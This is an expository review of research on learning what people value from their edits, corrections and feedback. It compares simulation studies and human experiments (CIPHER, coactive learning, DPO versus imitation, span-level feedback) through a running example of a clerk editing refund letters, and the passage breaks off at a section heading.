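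Suppose the robot considers both rules equally likely and sees her take the pavement. A robot that assumes she is literal lowers the probability that grass is allowed from one half to one third, while one that assumes she is teaching lowers it to zero. If she is literal and grass is allowed, the second robot wrongly becomes certain half the time that grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan proved that the same asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share one payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the combinations are:

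1. a teaching person and a robot that assumes teaching
2. a teaching person and a robot that assumes literal behaviour
3. a literal person and a robot that assumes literal behaviour
4. a literal person and a robot that assumes teaching

The proof needs only the definitions. Each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes, so with the same person, a robot that assumes correctly does at least as well as one that assumes wrongly. By definition, a person who teaches helps the literal robot at least as much as a literal person does. A robot that doesn't know which kind of person it has therefore loses more by wrongly assuming teaching than by wrongly assuming literal behaviour.

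They then tested this on routes that 60 online workers had drawn in an earlier experiment. The workers crossed a grid of tiles in three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose them two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. In one condition, workers earned only their own points, while in the other they also earned what a later learner scored after watching them. The literal robot guessed the rules more accurately in both conditions, although its lead when people were trying to teach was not statistically significant.

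People apparently taught less consistently than the pedagogic model assumed. The model was the better description of only 70% of the workers who had a reason to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which still beat the literal robot, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too. The experiment used routes on a grid, and people might correct text differently. The result still supports caution about assuming that a clerk approves of the parts of a letter they leave alone.

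### Different goals and false beliefs

The clerk may have read the deadline and kept it because she believed the rule allowed 14 days. She and the supervisor would then both want a letter that follows the rule, and would disagree only about what the rule says. A learner that ignores the possibility that she was mistaken could conclude that she wants customers to have less time.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how choices can, in principle, reveal goals separately from beliefs. A partial trajectory is a stretch of behaviour that stops before the outcome is known. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two short paths. Path A goes one step left, to the edge of the grid. Path B takes two steps towards the treasure. Someone who believes the left edge is a dead end will choose B, while someone who believes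 the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will choose A.

A learner can score such paths in three ways:

- The partial return adds up the rewards along the path. If each step costs one point, A scores −1 and B scores −2, so this method predicts that everyone prefers A, whatever they believe.
- The cumulative advantage adds up how good each step was compared with the best available move. A learner using this method assumes that the person knows how the grid works. If she wrongly believes in the shortcut and picks A, the learner infers that she values the left edge for its own sake.
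- The bootstrapped return adds the rewards along the path to V, the person's own forecast of what will follow from its last square. Her false belief then goes into V, and the rewards can still describe what she wants.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the bootstrapped return recovers the person's goals if some reward function describes her preferences over whole futures and she compares partial paths by imagining how each would continue. Her forecasts don't have to be right, but the proof also assumes that, in the future she imagines, the starting point stops mattering in the long run.

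In a simulation on a 25-square grid, two simulated people shared a goal, but only one believed in the shortcut. The learner recovered the same goal from both, though it needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step paths to reduce the average error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned more slowly when forecasts had more influence on the choices. Comparing only paths that ended on the same square helped, because the forecasts then cancelled out.

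For the refund letters, the equivalent would be to compare two closed cases. In one, the shop hears a customer's appeal on day 20, and in the other it turns the customer away. A clerk can choose between these without forecasting anything. But when she edits a letter, she compares two texts that no customer has received yet, so her view of the deadline is almost entirely a forecast. The grid simulation could separate the two parts because the same squares appeared in the middle of some paths and at the end of others, but an ordinary log of edits has no such variation.

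The method also depends on how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people judge each step against a move they wrongly believe is best, none of the three methods reliably recovers their goals.

### Who bears the cost

A clerk with perfect knowledge could still send a letter with the wrong deadline. Suppose looking up the rule takes her two minutes, 5% of the drafts are wrong, and each wrong deadline creates an hour of work for the complaints department. Checking saves the department an average of three minutes per letter and takes the clerk two. Without either making a mistake, a supervisor who counts everyone's time would want the check, while a clerk who counts only her own would skip it.

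Better inference doesn't remove this difference. A learner that models the clerk perfectly will correctly infer that the deadline isn't worth two minutes to her. The log has no record of the customer who loses the chance to appeal. Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't help either, because it assumes that the person and the learner share a payoff. To learn what the supervisor wants, a developer would need evidence from the supervisor, or from a clerk the shop has asked to judge on everyone's behalf.

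### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media is a large-scale example of behaviour differing from stated judgement. Platforms rank posts by predicting what users will do, such as replying or lingering. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted to see.

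In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and they also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to be shown others like it and answered questions about its emotions and politics.

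The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the tweets the algorithm selected and the most recent ones. A positive number means the selected tweets had more of the quality.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users want to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Users want to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
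| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |

Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more. They liked its political tweets less, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The gap is modest, and the study compared people's opinions with the output of an algorithm trained on many people's behaviour, not with each person's own clicks on the same tweets. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general.

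Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets, about 20 per person, by picking the ten each person most wanted to see. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. People's stated preferences were more considered, but they were still about their own feeds. An overseer responsible for the whole platform would also have to consider the people under attack.

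### How far a better model of the person can go

There is a good case for treating corrections as evidence of the values behind a verdict. Under Jeon and colleagues' rule, any signal gives information about a person's values if the learner correctly models her options and how she chooses among them. Several of the problems above then become modelling problems. A reject button can reveal how good an output must be for her to accept it, an advantage model can account for what she has grown used to, and a forecast term can account for her false beliefs.

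Stated judgements are also an imperfect standard for measuring corrections. People may give the answer they think a researcher wants, and their answers may predict their behaviour poorly. They also tire, a risk Milli and colleagues acknowledge in their Twitter study, where each participant rated about 20 tweets. The direction of the bias can vary too. In that study, ranking by stated preference may have increased people's exposure to their own political side, but Agan and colleagues found that on Facebook it reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group.

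Some behaviour also tracks stated values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and measured which values appeared in each person's feed. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The algorithm tended to promote posts expressing values that people ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.15.

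To find out why, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. The correlations between people's stated values and the values in the posts they reacted to depended on the kind of reaction:

| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The algorithm may go wrong partly because it relies heavily on replies, the behaviour that matches people's values least. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the university's summary of the study, claims that users engage more with content they disagree with. That overstates the result, since likes and reposts fit people's values and replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions. The evidence on replies is also limited, because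 the study recorded only about 65 of them, among 961 reactions from 149 people, and didn't test whether they caused the mismatch.

For the clerk's letters, this suggests that a developer should find out which corrections agree with considered judgement before deciding how much weight to give each. Predicting her corrections accurately isn't enough. Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring the goal behind it. Translated to letters, it has nine edits from clerks whose main concern we know:

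| Clerk's concern | Edits greeting | Edits middle | Edits deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rules | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly. Model 2 is right about the clerks concerned with tone but wrongly expects those concerned with rules to edit the middle two thirds of the time. Model 1 makes the nine edits four times as probable. But if a learner starts with even odds between the two concerns, an edit to the middle tells it nothing under model 1, while under model 2 it points to rules with a probability of two thirds. Since only the three middle edits are ambiguous, model 1 gives the true concerns a joint probability of 0.125 and model 2 gives them 0.148. (The paper misprints an exponent here, but its conclusion is right.)

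The better predictor loses because the odds were set as even, when six of the nine edits came from clerks concerned with rules. With odds of two to one, model 1 wins by 0.148 to 0.128. A fully correct model of the person would therefore work as its defenders claim, but improving one part of a flawed model can make the inference worse. If the clerk never looked at the deadline, even a perfect model of her can't recover a judgement she didn't make.

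### Having the same people correct and judge

To find out how well corrections can substitute for judgements, researchers would need the same people to correct and judge the same outputs. Neither social media study did this. Milli and colleagues asked for opinions on individual tweets but took the behaviour from an algorithm, while Epstein and colleagues recorded each person's behaviour but compared it with a general survey of values.

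*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) comes closer. Writers edited paragraphs by three language models and scored the quality of each original and edited version from 1 to 10. But they scored the original just after looking for its faults, and the edited version just after working on it. They also had no use for the paragraphs themselves, and were asked to improve the text as they saw fit. They were therefore acting as editors both when they edited and when they scored, so the study leaves out the clerk's reason for correcting.

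Clerks could correct drafts of real refund letters, with a safety check before any letter went to a customer. The researchers would plant wrong deadlines in some drafts and log whether the clerk opened the appeal rule. A week or more later, each clerk would accept or reject the original and corrected letters by the shop's rules, without being told which version was hers. Half of the clerks would judge first and correct later, in case one task affected the other. Supervisors would judge the same letters, and everyone would judge some letters twice to show how consistent their verdicts are.

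That consistency sets the standard for the corrections. If a model trained on a clerk's corrections predicts her verdicts about as well as her own earlier verdicts do, asking her for separate judgements would add little. The model could still fail to predict the supervisor's verdicts, which would point to a difference between the two people's standards or knowledge. The planted deadlines would help explain any gap. If a clerk catches them when judging but not when correcting, she knows the rule but didn't apply it to her own task. If she misses them both times, she probably doesn't know the rule, and the shop would have to teach it to her or ask someone else.

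## What simulations show about learning from edits

In a simulation, the researcher writes down a preference, such as "short, warm, no jargon", and has a program edit drafts to satisfy it. The learner sees only the edits, and the researcher can then compare what it learned with the original preference. This comparison would be less reliable with real clerks, because researchers could ask each clerk what she wanted from a letter but would have no sure way to check her answer. It is also practical to have a simulated editor correct thousands of drafts.

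The drawback is that a simulated editor usually has one fixed aim and pursues it every time. A clerk gets tired, overlooks things and changes her mind about how friendly the shop should sound. Most simulations leave out this behavior or replace it with random errors. They also have no separate overseer, because researchers judge the result by the same preference that guides the editor. A method that does well in these simulations can recover what a corrector wants, but a supervisor may want something else.

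### An edit only has to be an improvement

In coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed in 2012, the system writes a draft, the user returns a somewhat improved version, and the system learns that the new version is better. The user's version only has to improve on the draft, which matters because a letter edited by a clerk, for example, is rarely the best one possible. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models.

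The theory measures an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. If R is how much the user values a letter, an edit is α-informative when

R(edited) − R(draft) ≥ α · (R(best) − R(draft))

with α above 0 and at most 1. If the draft is worth 4 points and the best possible letter 10, an edit that raises it to 7 meets the condition with α = 0.5, and one that raises it to 4.6 meets it with α = 0.1. To allow for edits that fall short or make the letter worse, the theory subtracts a slack term, ξ, from the right-hand side.

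Tucker and colleagues prove that, on average, the drafts fall short of the best letters by at most

(average ξ + average ranking loss) / α

The ranking loss is the difference in value between a draft and its edited version when the system ranks the two in the wrong order. The system always shows the draft it scores highest, so whenever the user improves on that draft, the system must have ranked the two versions wrongly, and its loss on that pair equals the improvement. Leaving slack aside, an edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the draft and the best possible one, so that gap is at most the improvement divided by α. A system that gets better at ranking such pairs therefore writes better drafts.

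This guarantee is about the user's own values. Suppose instead that R is the supervisor's standard, that a wrong deadline lowers the score by five points, and that the clerk never corrects one. Once the model has learned her tone, she sends its drafts unchanged, so the improvement is zero while the gap is still five points. The condition then holds only if ξ is 5α, and dividing by α gives a permanent shortfall of five points, so the model could keep writing "14 days" without contradicting the theorem.

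Collecting edits from people would have cost too much, so Tucker and colleagues trained an "expert" model for each task and used the score that DPO derives from it as R. In one version, the expert wrote several answers and returned the weakest one that was still better than the draft. In another, it rewrote only the last few tokens (words or pieces of words). The learning model then trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. It improved even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of a summary.

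For comparison, other models were trained on choices between two of the model's own drafts. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the untrained one. The summariser had 7 billion parameters and the assistant 13 billion.

| Feedback | Summaries | Helpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly improved versions | 67% | 59% |
| Slightly improved versions, with errors | 67% | 59% |
| Picks between two drafts, no errors | 56% | 54% |

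Edits had an advantage here because the expert could supply text the model hadn't written, as the clerk does when she types 30. Real edits have the same advantage only if the editor knows something the model doesn't. In a smaller test on film reviews, the weakest edits, with α set to 0.1, did about as well as picks.

The row with errors is weaker evidence that careless editing does little harm than its error rates suggest. By late in training, the "improved" version was worse than the draft in over 35% of the summary pairs and over 45% of the assistant pairs. But these errors were mild, since they occurred when none of the expert's answers beat the draft and the simulator returned the best of those answers. A clerk who always overlooks the deadline may make fewer errors, but they all point in the same direction, so more data won't average them out.

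### Writing down what the editor seems to want

Most of the recent work on edits builds on *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). Its method leaves the model unchanged, infers a written description of the user's preference from their edits, and adds that description to the model's instructions. This takes less computation than retraining a model for each user, and a clerk could read and correct the description.

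The method, CIPHER, works in four steps:

1. It finds the past requests most similar to the new one and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
2. A language model combines these into one description and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is larger than a set threshold, the language model writes the preference that would best explain it. Otherwise, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

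The last rule treats a barely edited draft as evidence that the description was right, which would be a mistake if the clerk was in a hurry.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents from five sources and writing emails from four kinds of notes. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each source or kind of note. For instance, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief and in bullet points, while those of news articles had to be playful stories for young children. CIPHER had to work out from the text which preference applied.

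GPT-4 played the user for 200 rounds. It first checked whether a draft satisfied the preference and edited only if it didn't, because without this check it rewrote drafts that were already fine. The researchers counted how many tokens it inserted, deleted or replaced in total:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
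| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. These reductions were 37% and 78% of what knowing the true preference would have achieved. For summaries, learning a single preference for all documents was worse than learning nothing, probably because a style that suits one source is wrong for another. A shop would have the same problem if it used a clerk's edits to apologies as a guide for writing payment reminders.

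Fewer edits didn't always mean a more accurate description of the user's preference. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred preference was closer to the true preference for its source than to the preferences for the other sources. For emails, the version of CIPHER that needed the least editing passed this check only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version passed 49% of the time but needed 50% more editing. The results varied a lot between the three runs, so the ranking of the two versions is uncertain. The hidden preferences also overlap, so a description of the wrong one can still save some edits.

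### What happens when people do the editing

Gao and colleagues also gave three people the hidden preferences and asked them to edit 20 summaries, some written by CIPHER and some by a model that knew the true preference. Each person changed an average of 211 tokens across all of CIPHER's summaries. If half of the 20 were CIPHER's, they changed about 21 tokens per summary, compared with about 165 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the summaries were different, but the people seem to have edited far less than GPT-4 to satisfy the same preferences.

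Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested this with a simplified version of the same set-up in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. They first had GPT-4o edit summaries of 20 Wikipedia articles for a given audience, such as children or managers. One learning method showed the summariser the last five edits, and another kept a running list of inferred preferences. After only one example, both methods beat a summariser that ignored the edits, but they then stopped improving.

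Thirty people then edited ten summaries each. Showing the summariser their past edits produced no significant improvement. Using the running list did, but everyone in that group seemed to have simply cut sentences, and Gröner and Chiou suspect that the list's longer loading times had driven away the more careful participants. They conclude that neither method helped.

GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preference easy to infer. Its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. When one person shortened a summary, the program recorded that the user had shortened it but not by how much, and later summaries stayed as long as before.

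The study is small. Of the 76 people recruited, 12 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded another 34. Sixteen of these had left the first summary unchanged, which the researchers read as a sign that they weren't taking the task seriously, though some may have thought the summary was good enough. A looser filter still led to similar conclusions. Fatigue may have mattered less than one would expect, since people whose summariser ignored their edits didn't edit less towards the end.

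Before editing, participants rated how well each summary suited its audience on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings correlated at only −0.32 with the amount of editing, so editing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in a person's ratings. Simulations usually score a method by how much editing it saves. If the ratings are a fair guide to what people think of the drafts, a method could save a lot of editing without improving their opinions much.

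Newer simulations use more detailed user profiles. *TellOnce* (2026), which studies corrections to coding agents, uses three private profiles with conditions and exceptions for each preference. *PRISM-X* (2026) gives GPT-4o a real participant's profile, including their own account of how an AI should behave. The added detail could make the preferences more realistic, but the profiles in *TellOnce* are fixed, so its simulated users' preferences still never change.

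### Three ways to train on the same edit

Suppose the clerk turns a stiff letter into a warmer one. A developer can train a model to imitate the warmer letter, use both letters as a preference pair, or count the changes as a penalty. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses all three methods and tests the first two.

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to make the edited letter more probable and doesn't use the draft. The preference method is DPO, with the edited letter preferred over the draft. The cost method works like RLHF, but replaces the reward model with a model that predicts how much the user would edit a draft.

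The theory defines the best policy, π*, by the formula behind DPO, but replaces the reward with a cost, the expected amount of editing. If the clerk would leave the letter unchanged whether it says 14 days or 30, both versions have zero cost, and nothing in the theory favors the correct one.

Misra and colleagues then make two assumptions about the user. The first is what they call the balance equation:

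P(user edits A into B) / P(user edits B into A) = π*(B) / π*(A)

If the clerk would turn the stiff letter into the warm one 30% of the time and the warm one into the stiff one 10% of the time, the best policy writes the warm letter three times as often as the stiff one. The pairs therefore follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower editing cost as the higher score. This justifies using DPO even though the user wrote one of the two texts. The second assumption is that the user has at least probability γ of turning any draft into the best letter in a single edit.

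Under these assumptions, one round of imitation closes only part of the distance to the best policy, however many edits the developer collects, because the model learns to write what its old drafts looked like after one round of editing. If half of the model's probability is on the wrong letters and γ is 0.2, up to 40% may still be on them after one round. Retraining repeatedly helps because users then edit the improved drafts. With enough data in each round, that upper limit would fall to 32% after two rounds and about 5% after ten.

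DPO doesn't have this limit, but it needs edits that cover the differences that matter. If the log contains hardly any pairs whose deadlines differ, DPO needs far more data to learn which deadline is right. The cost method is most efficient when the amount of editing depends on the text in a simple way and the original model already writes good letters fairly often. With all three methods, halving the error that data can remove takes about four times as many edits.

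Imitation suits users whose edits leave little to improve, while DPO suits users whose edits only partly improve the output. A developer may not know which kind of user the product has, so Misra and colleagues tried two ways of combining the methods. Early combination adds the two objectives together in one training run. Late combination trains separate models with imitation, DPO and early combination, then chooses among them during use. After trying each model once, it picks the one whose outputs have needed the least editing on average so far, with a bonus for models it has rarely tried.

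The experiments used Gao and colleagues' two tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B as the writer and Qwen 3 32B as the editor. The training logs had 20,000 summaries for one task and 10,000 emails for the other. A "strong" editor enforced every part of the hidden preference, while a "weak" editor enforced a random selection of the parts each time. The final test always used the strong editor and ran for 200 rounds. The table shows how much editing the drafts needed, relative to their length, averaged over three runs. The columns give the task and the editor that produced the training data.

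| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early combination | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late combination | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better on summaries when the training edits came from the strong editor. When the edits came from the weak editor, DPO did better than imitation on average, though for summaries the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The theory doesn't explain why DPO trained on the strong editor's summaries did worse than no training at all, or why adding imitation to DPO reduced the editing to 0.21, far below the level for either method alone.

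Early combination was best for summaries, and DPO was best for emails. Late combination was never best, but on these averages it was always within 0.09 of the best method. Early combination fell 0.15 behind for emails with the weak editor. On the paper's own worst-case measure, the two methods were almost level, at 0.159 and 0.161. The main trends stayed the same when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, did the editing in the final test.

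DPO and early combination also produced models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off every method's output once it began repeating, so the low costs in the table partly depend on that cutoff. They left out the cost method because it was hard to implement. No people edited the drafts.

Misra and colleagues argue that users' edits should be of reasonable quality because users have a stake in the result. That is plausible for tone, which the clerk cares about. But even the weak editor picks a new selection of preferences for each edit, so every preference turns up many times over thousands of edits. If the clerk never checks the deadline, none of her edits will correct it. By the supervisor's standard, γ is then zero for any draft with the wrong deadline, so the theory's second assumption fails.

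### Edits compared with other kinds of feedback

An edit can carry more bits than a rating or a pick, but a model won't necessarily learn more from it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk or merging a car into traffic. Programs generated all the feedback from the known reward and from expert agents. Three of the kinds were comparisons, demonstrations and 1-to-10 ratings of short clips. A fourth, corrections, paired a clip with an expert's better attempt from the same starting point. The other two were descriptions, which each gave a score to a group of similar situations and actions, and descriptive preferences, which showed which of two such groups was better.

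For each kind of feedback, a reward model learned from about 10,000 examples, and a new agent then trained on the model's scores. When the feedback had no errors, the two descriptive kinds generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked better on a swimming task. Comparisons, the standard choice for language models, had no general advantage.

Metz and colleagues then added random errors. As the errors grew, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. On one running task, moderate errors sometimes improved the agents' results, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that errors mostly affect pairs of similar quality, which would make the reward model learn mainly from clearer differences.

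Descriptions may have held up well partly because of how the simulator made them. Each description started from the average true reward of a whole group of situations, which a person would find hard to judge. The corrections also differed from the clerk's because an expert redid the entire clip. The added errors followed a bell curve, so they can't represent someone who consistently overlooks one feature.

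Mixing all six kinds of feedback gave uneven results. The researchers averaged the scores from the six reward models, first equally and then with more weight on the more certain models. On the running task, HalfCheetah, the mixture matched the best single kind. On a walking task, Walker2d, it did at best as well as the average single kind. Preliminary tests suggested that a selection of kinds works better than all six together. A shop therefore has reason to test which signals help before combining clicks, edits and ratings into one score.

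A reward model's agreement with the true reward was also a poor predictor of the agent's performance. On a task with a humanoid robot, agents came close to expert performance even though their reward models agreed little with the true reward. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, agents did poorly despite high agreement. Good performance on a task is therefore weak evidence that the system has learned what the person values.

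### Changing the scene instead of the motion

A correction can also be ambiguous because it changes several things at once. When someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table's edge, takes a longer path and changes its posture. Any of these could be the reason for the push. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot instead repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person moved only the laptop, its position must be the reason the motion was unacceptable.

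The clerk could do the equivalent by keeping the letter and changing the case. Suppose private customers have 30 days to appeal and companies have 14, and the letter gives a private customer 14. If the clerk changes the customer to a company and then accepts the letter, she shows that the deadline depends on the type of customer. Changing 14 to 30 in the letter would correct the deadline without showing this.

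In the most informative test, a cup stood next to the laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. None of the models could learn this from corrections to the robot's motion, because moving away from one object also meant moving away from the other. When the correction moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid. It describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop to the left has the same effect as moving the hand to the right. Two models that had to learn such relations learned too wide an area, and an older method failed to connect the preference with the laptop.

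Ngui and colleagues made all of these corrections themselves, without study participants or a simulated user. They knew which object mattered and moved it for that reason, whereas someone at home might move a laptop to use it. The researchers plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

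## Experiments in which people mark, rewrite or reject outputs

Simulations can't show whether a detailed correction is worth a person's time, because simulated editors cost little to run and don't get bored. A clerk can reject a letter in a second, but marking an incorrect deadline in it takes longer, and typing the correct one takes longer still. Experiments with people can measure both this extra time and how much the more detailed corrections improve a model.

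### Four ways to correct a description

Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, showed people short video clips, each with a one-sentence description that might be wrong. For example, the description "Person carries bags of books up the stairs" went with a clip of someone carrying paper towels. Each participant used one of four methods throughout:

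- Yes/no: say whether the description is correct.
- Marking: select the wrong words, here "bags of books".
- Replacing: select the wrong words and type the right ones.
- Free text: rewrite the description, correct it or add to it in any way.

The study had 149 online participants, with a median age of 20, who received extra credit. The researchers dropped 13 whose feedback was poor, which left between 31 and 35 people per method. Everyone had 30 minutes for up to 100 clips, so those who finished spent at most 18 seconds per clip on average. Half of the descriptions were correct, a quarter had one error, 15% had two, and 10% were completely wrong.

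Yes/no was the fastest method, followed by marking. Replacing and free text were the slowest, with no significant difference between them overall. People sped up with every method, mostly after the first 25 clips.

The researchers scored the feedback by splitting each description into parts, such as the person, action, object and place. Participants earned a point for each part they correctly kept, changed or removed, and their score was the total points divided by the number of parts. A yes/no answer could only score zero or one, while people who typed could score above one by adding correct details. Because the possible scores differed by method, changes over time are more informative than differences between methods.

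Free text scored highest for the first 75 clips. In the last 25, it scored below both marking and replacing, and people writing free text also became faster than those replacing words. The University of Florida's *Keeping humans in the loop* (2026), a summary of the study, attributes the drop to boredom or fatigue. That is plausible, but the researchers recorded only response times and the feedback. Some participants may have rushed to finish within 30 minutes, and the slowest may not have reached the last 25 clips.

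Marking and replacing gave more consistent scores, perhaps because they make people check the description word by word. A business that wants feedback on many letters may therefore get more consistent results from marked passages than from written comments.

### Accuracy per clip and per minute

Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two models that can process video. The models' task was to detect whether a description matched its clip. They trained the models on 80 clips and tested them on ten others.

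| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes/no | 80% | 65% |
| Marking | 80% | 57% |
| Replacing | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text gave the best results with both models. Marking carries more bits than yes/no feedback, but it did no better with one model and worse with the other. The researchers suggest that people may disagree about which words are wrong, which would make the training data noisier.

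The published times appear only in a chart, scaled by clip and description length, so we can't calculate exact gains per minute. With LLaVA-NeXT-Video, yes/no raised accuracy by 40 points and free text by 50, so free text gains more per minute only if it takes less than 1.25 times as long. With Video-LLaVA, the limit is 1.4 times. For replacing words, it is about 1.1 times with either model. The researchers describe yes/no as needing substantially less time than the other methods, so it probably gained the most per minute. Marking almost certainly gained less per minute than yes/no, because it took longer and gave no clear improvement in accuracy.

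The richer signal still works better if the number of clips is limited. If people's time is the limit, a developer might prefer yes/no answers on more clips. But every method used the same 80 training clips, so the study didn't test whether accuracy would keep rising with more.

These accuracies are also a weak measure of what the models learned about videos. There were only ten test clips, so each one accounts for a tenth of the score. The prompt also included a person's feedback on the clip being judged. In the yes/no version, it stated that the user had answered "no", then asked whether the description was accurate, so a model could do well by copying that answer. With free text, a model could compare the description with the feedback and ignore the video. The results mainly show how well a model can use someone's feedback on an output, and they are little evidence of how well it would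 judge outputs nobody has checked.

The researchers also tried to get rich feedback with less effort by having another model, Llama 3, turn the simpler feedback into full sentences. With replaced words, this raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%, but with yes/no answers, accuracy fell from 65% to 26%. Llama 3 was told that a description was wrong but not what the video showed, so it made up a plausible alternative. A model told only that the clerk rejected a letter could likewise make up a complaint about its tone.

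### When reading takes most of the time

If someone takes ten seconds to watch a clip and judge its description, spending another ten seconds typing a correction doubles the time. If the output takes seven minutes to read, the same ten seconds adds about 2%.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues collected feedback on longer outputs. GPT-4.1 wrote difficult questions about reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers, and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question twice. Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "too wordy", and chose the better answer. Doing all this took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone. The annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, but only 0.5 liked ones.

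The same Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. If a clerk marked the greeting and the deadline of a letter, the first rewrite would change the greeting and the second would also change the deadline. Each version is meant to improve on the one before, so the letter would yield two training pairs. The 277 annotated answers yielded 1,303 pairs.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama on different kinds of pairs and compared the models' answers to new questions. Four people made 263 comparisons, and an automatic judge based on GPT-4 made 2,898. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

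| Training data | Rated by people | Rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of fully rewritten answers | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary A/B choices | 1465 | 1376 |
| First rewritten passage only | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original paired with full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Single-passage steps, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Single-passage steps, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

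Based on people's ratings, the model trained on all the steps should beat the one trained on A/B choices about 73% of the time. Its 169-point lead is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points. The lead is larger and more precisely estimated with GPT-4's ratings. The small advantage over training on full rewrites isn't statistically significant.

Compared with no further training, A/B choices added 82 points and the stepwise method added 251. That is about three times the gain for 9% more of the annotators' time, so here the richer signal also wins per minute. (A footnote in the paper credits the extra time with a rise from 1612 to 1634, but 1612 is the rating for full rewrites, which need the same annotations.)

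The comparison with A/B choices isn't entirely fair, because the models trained on rewrites had first learned to imitate the fully rewritten answers and the A/B model hadn't. Imitation alone brought no improvement, but it may have prepared the models for the next stage. The experiment also didn't test rewrites based on Llama's own criticism, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the human marks.

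### Why it helps to locate the fault

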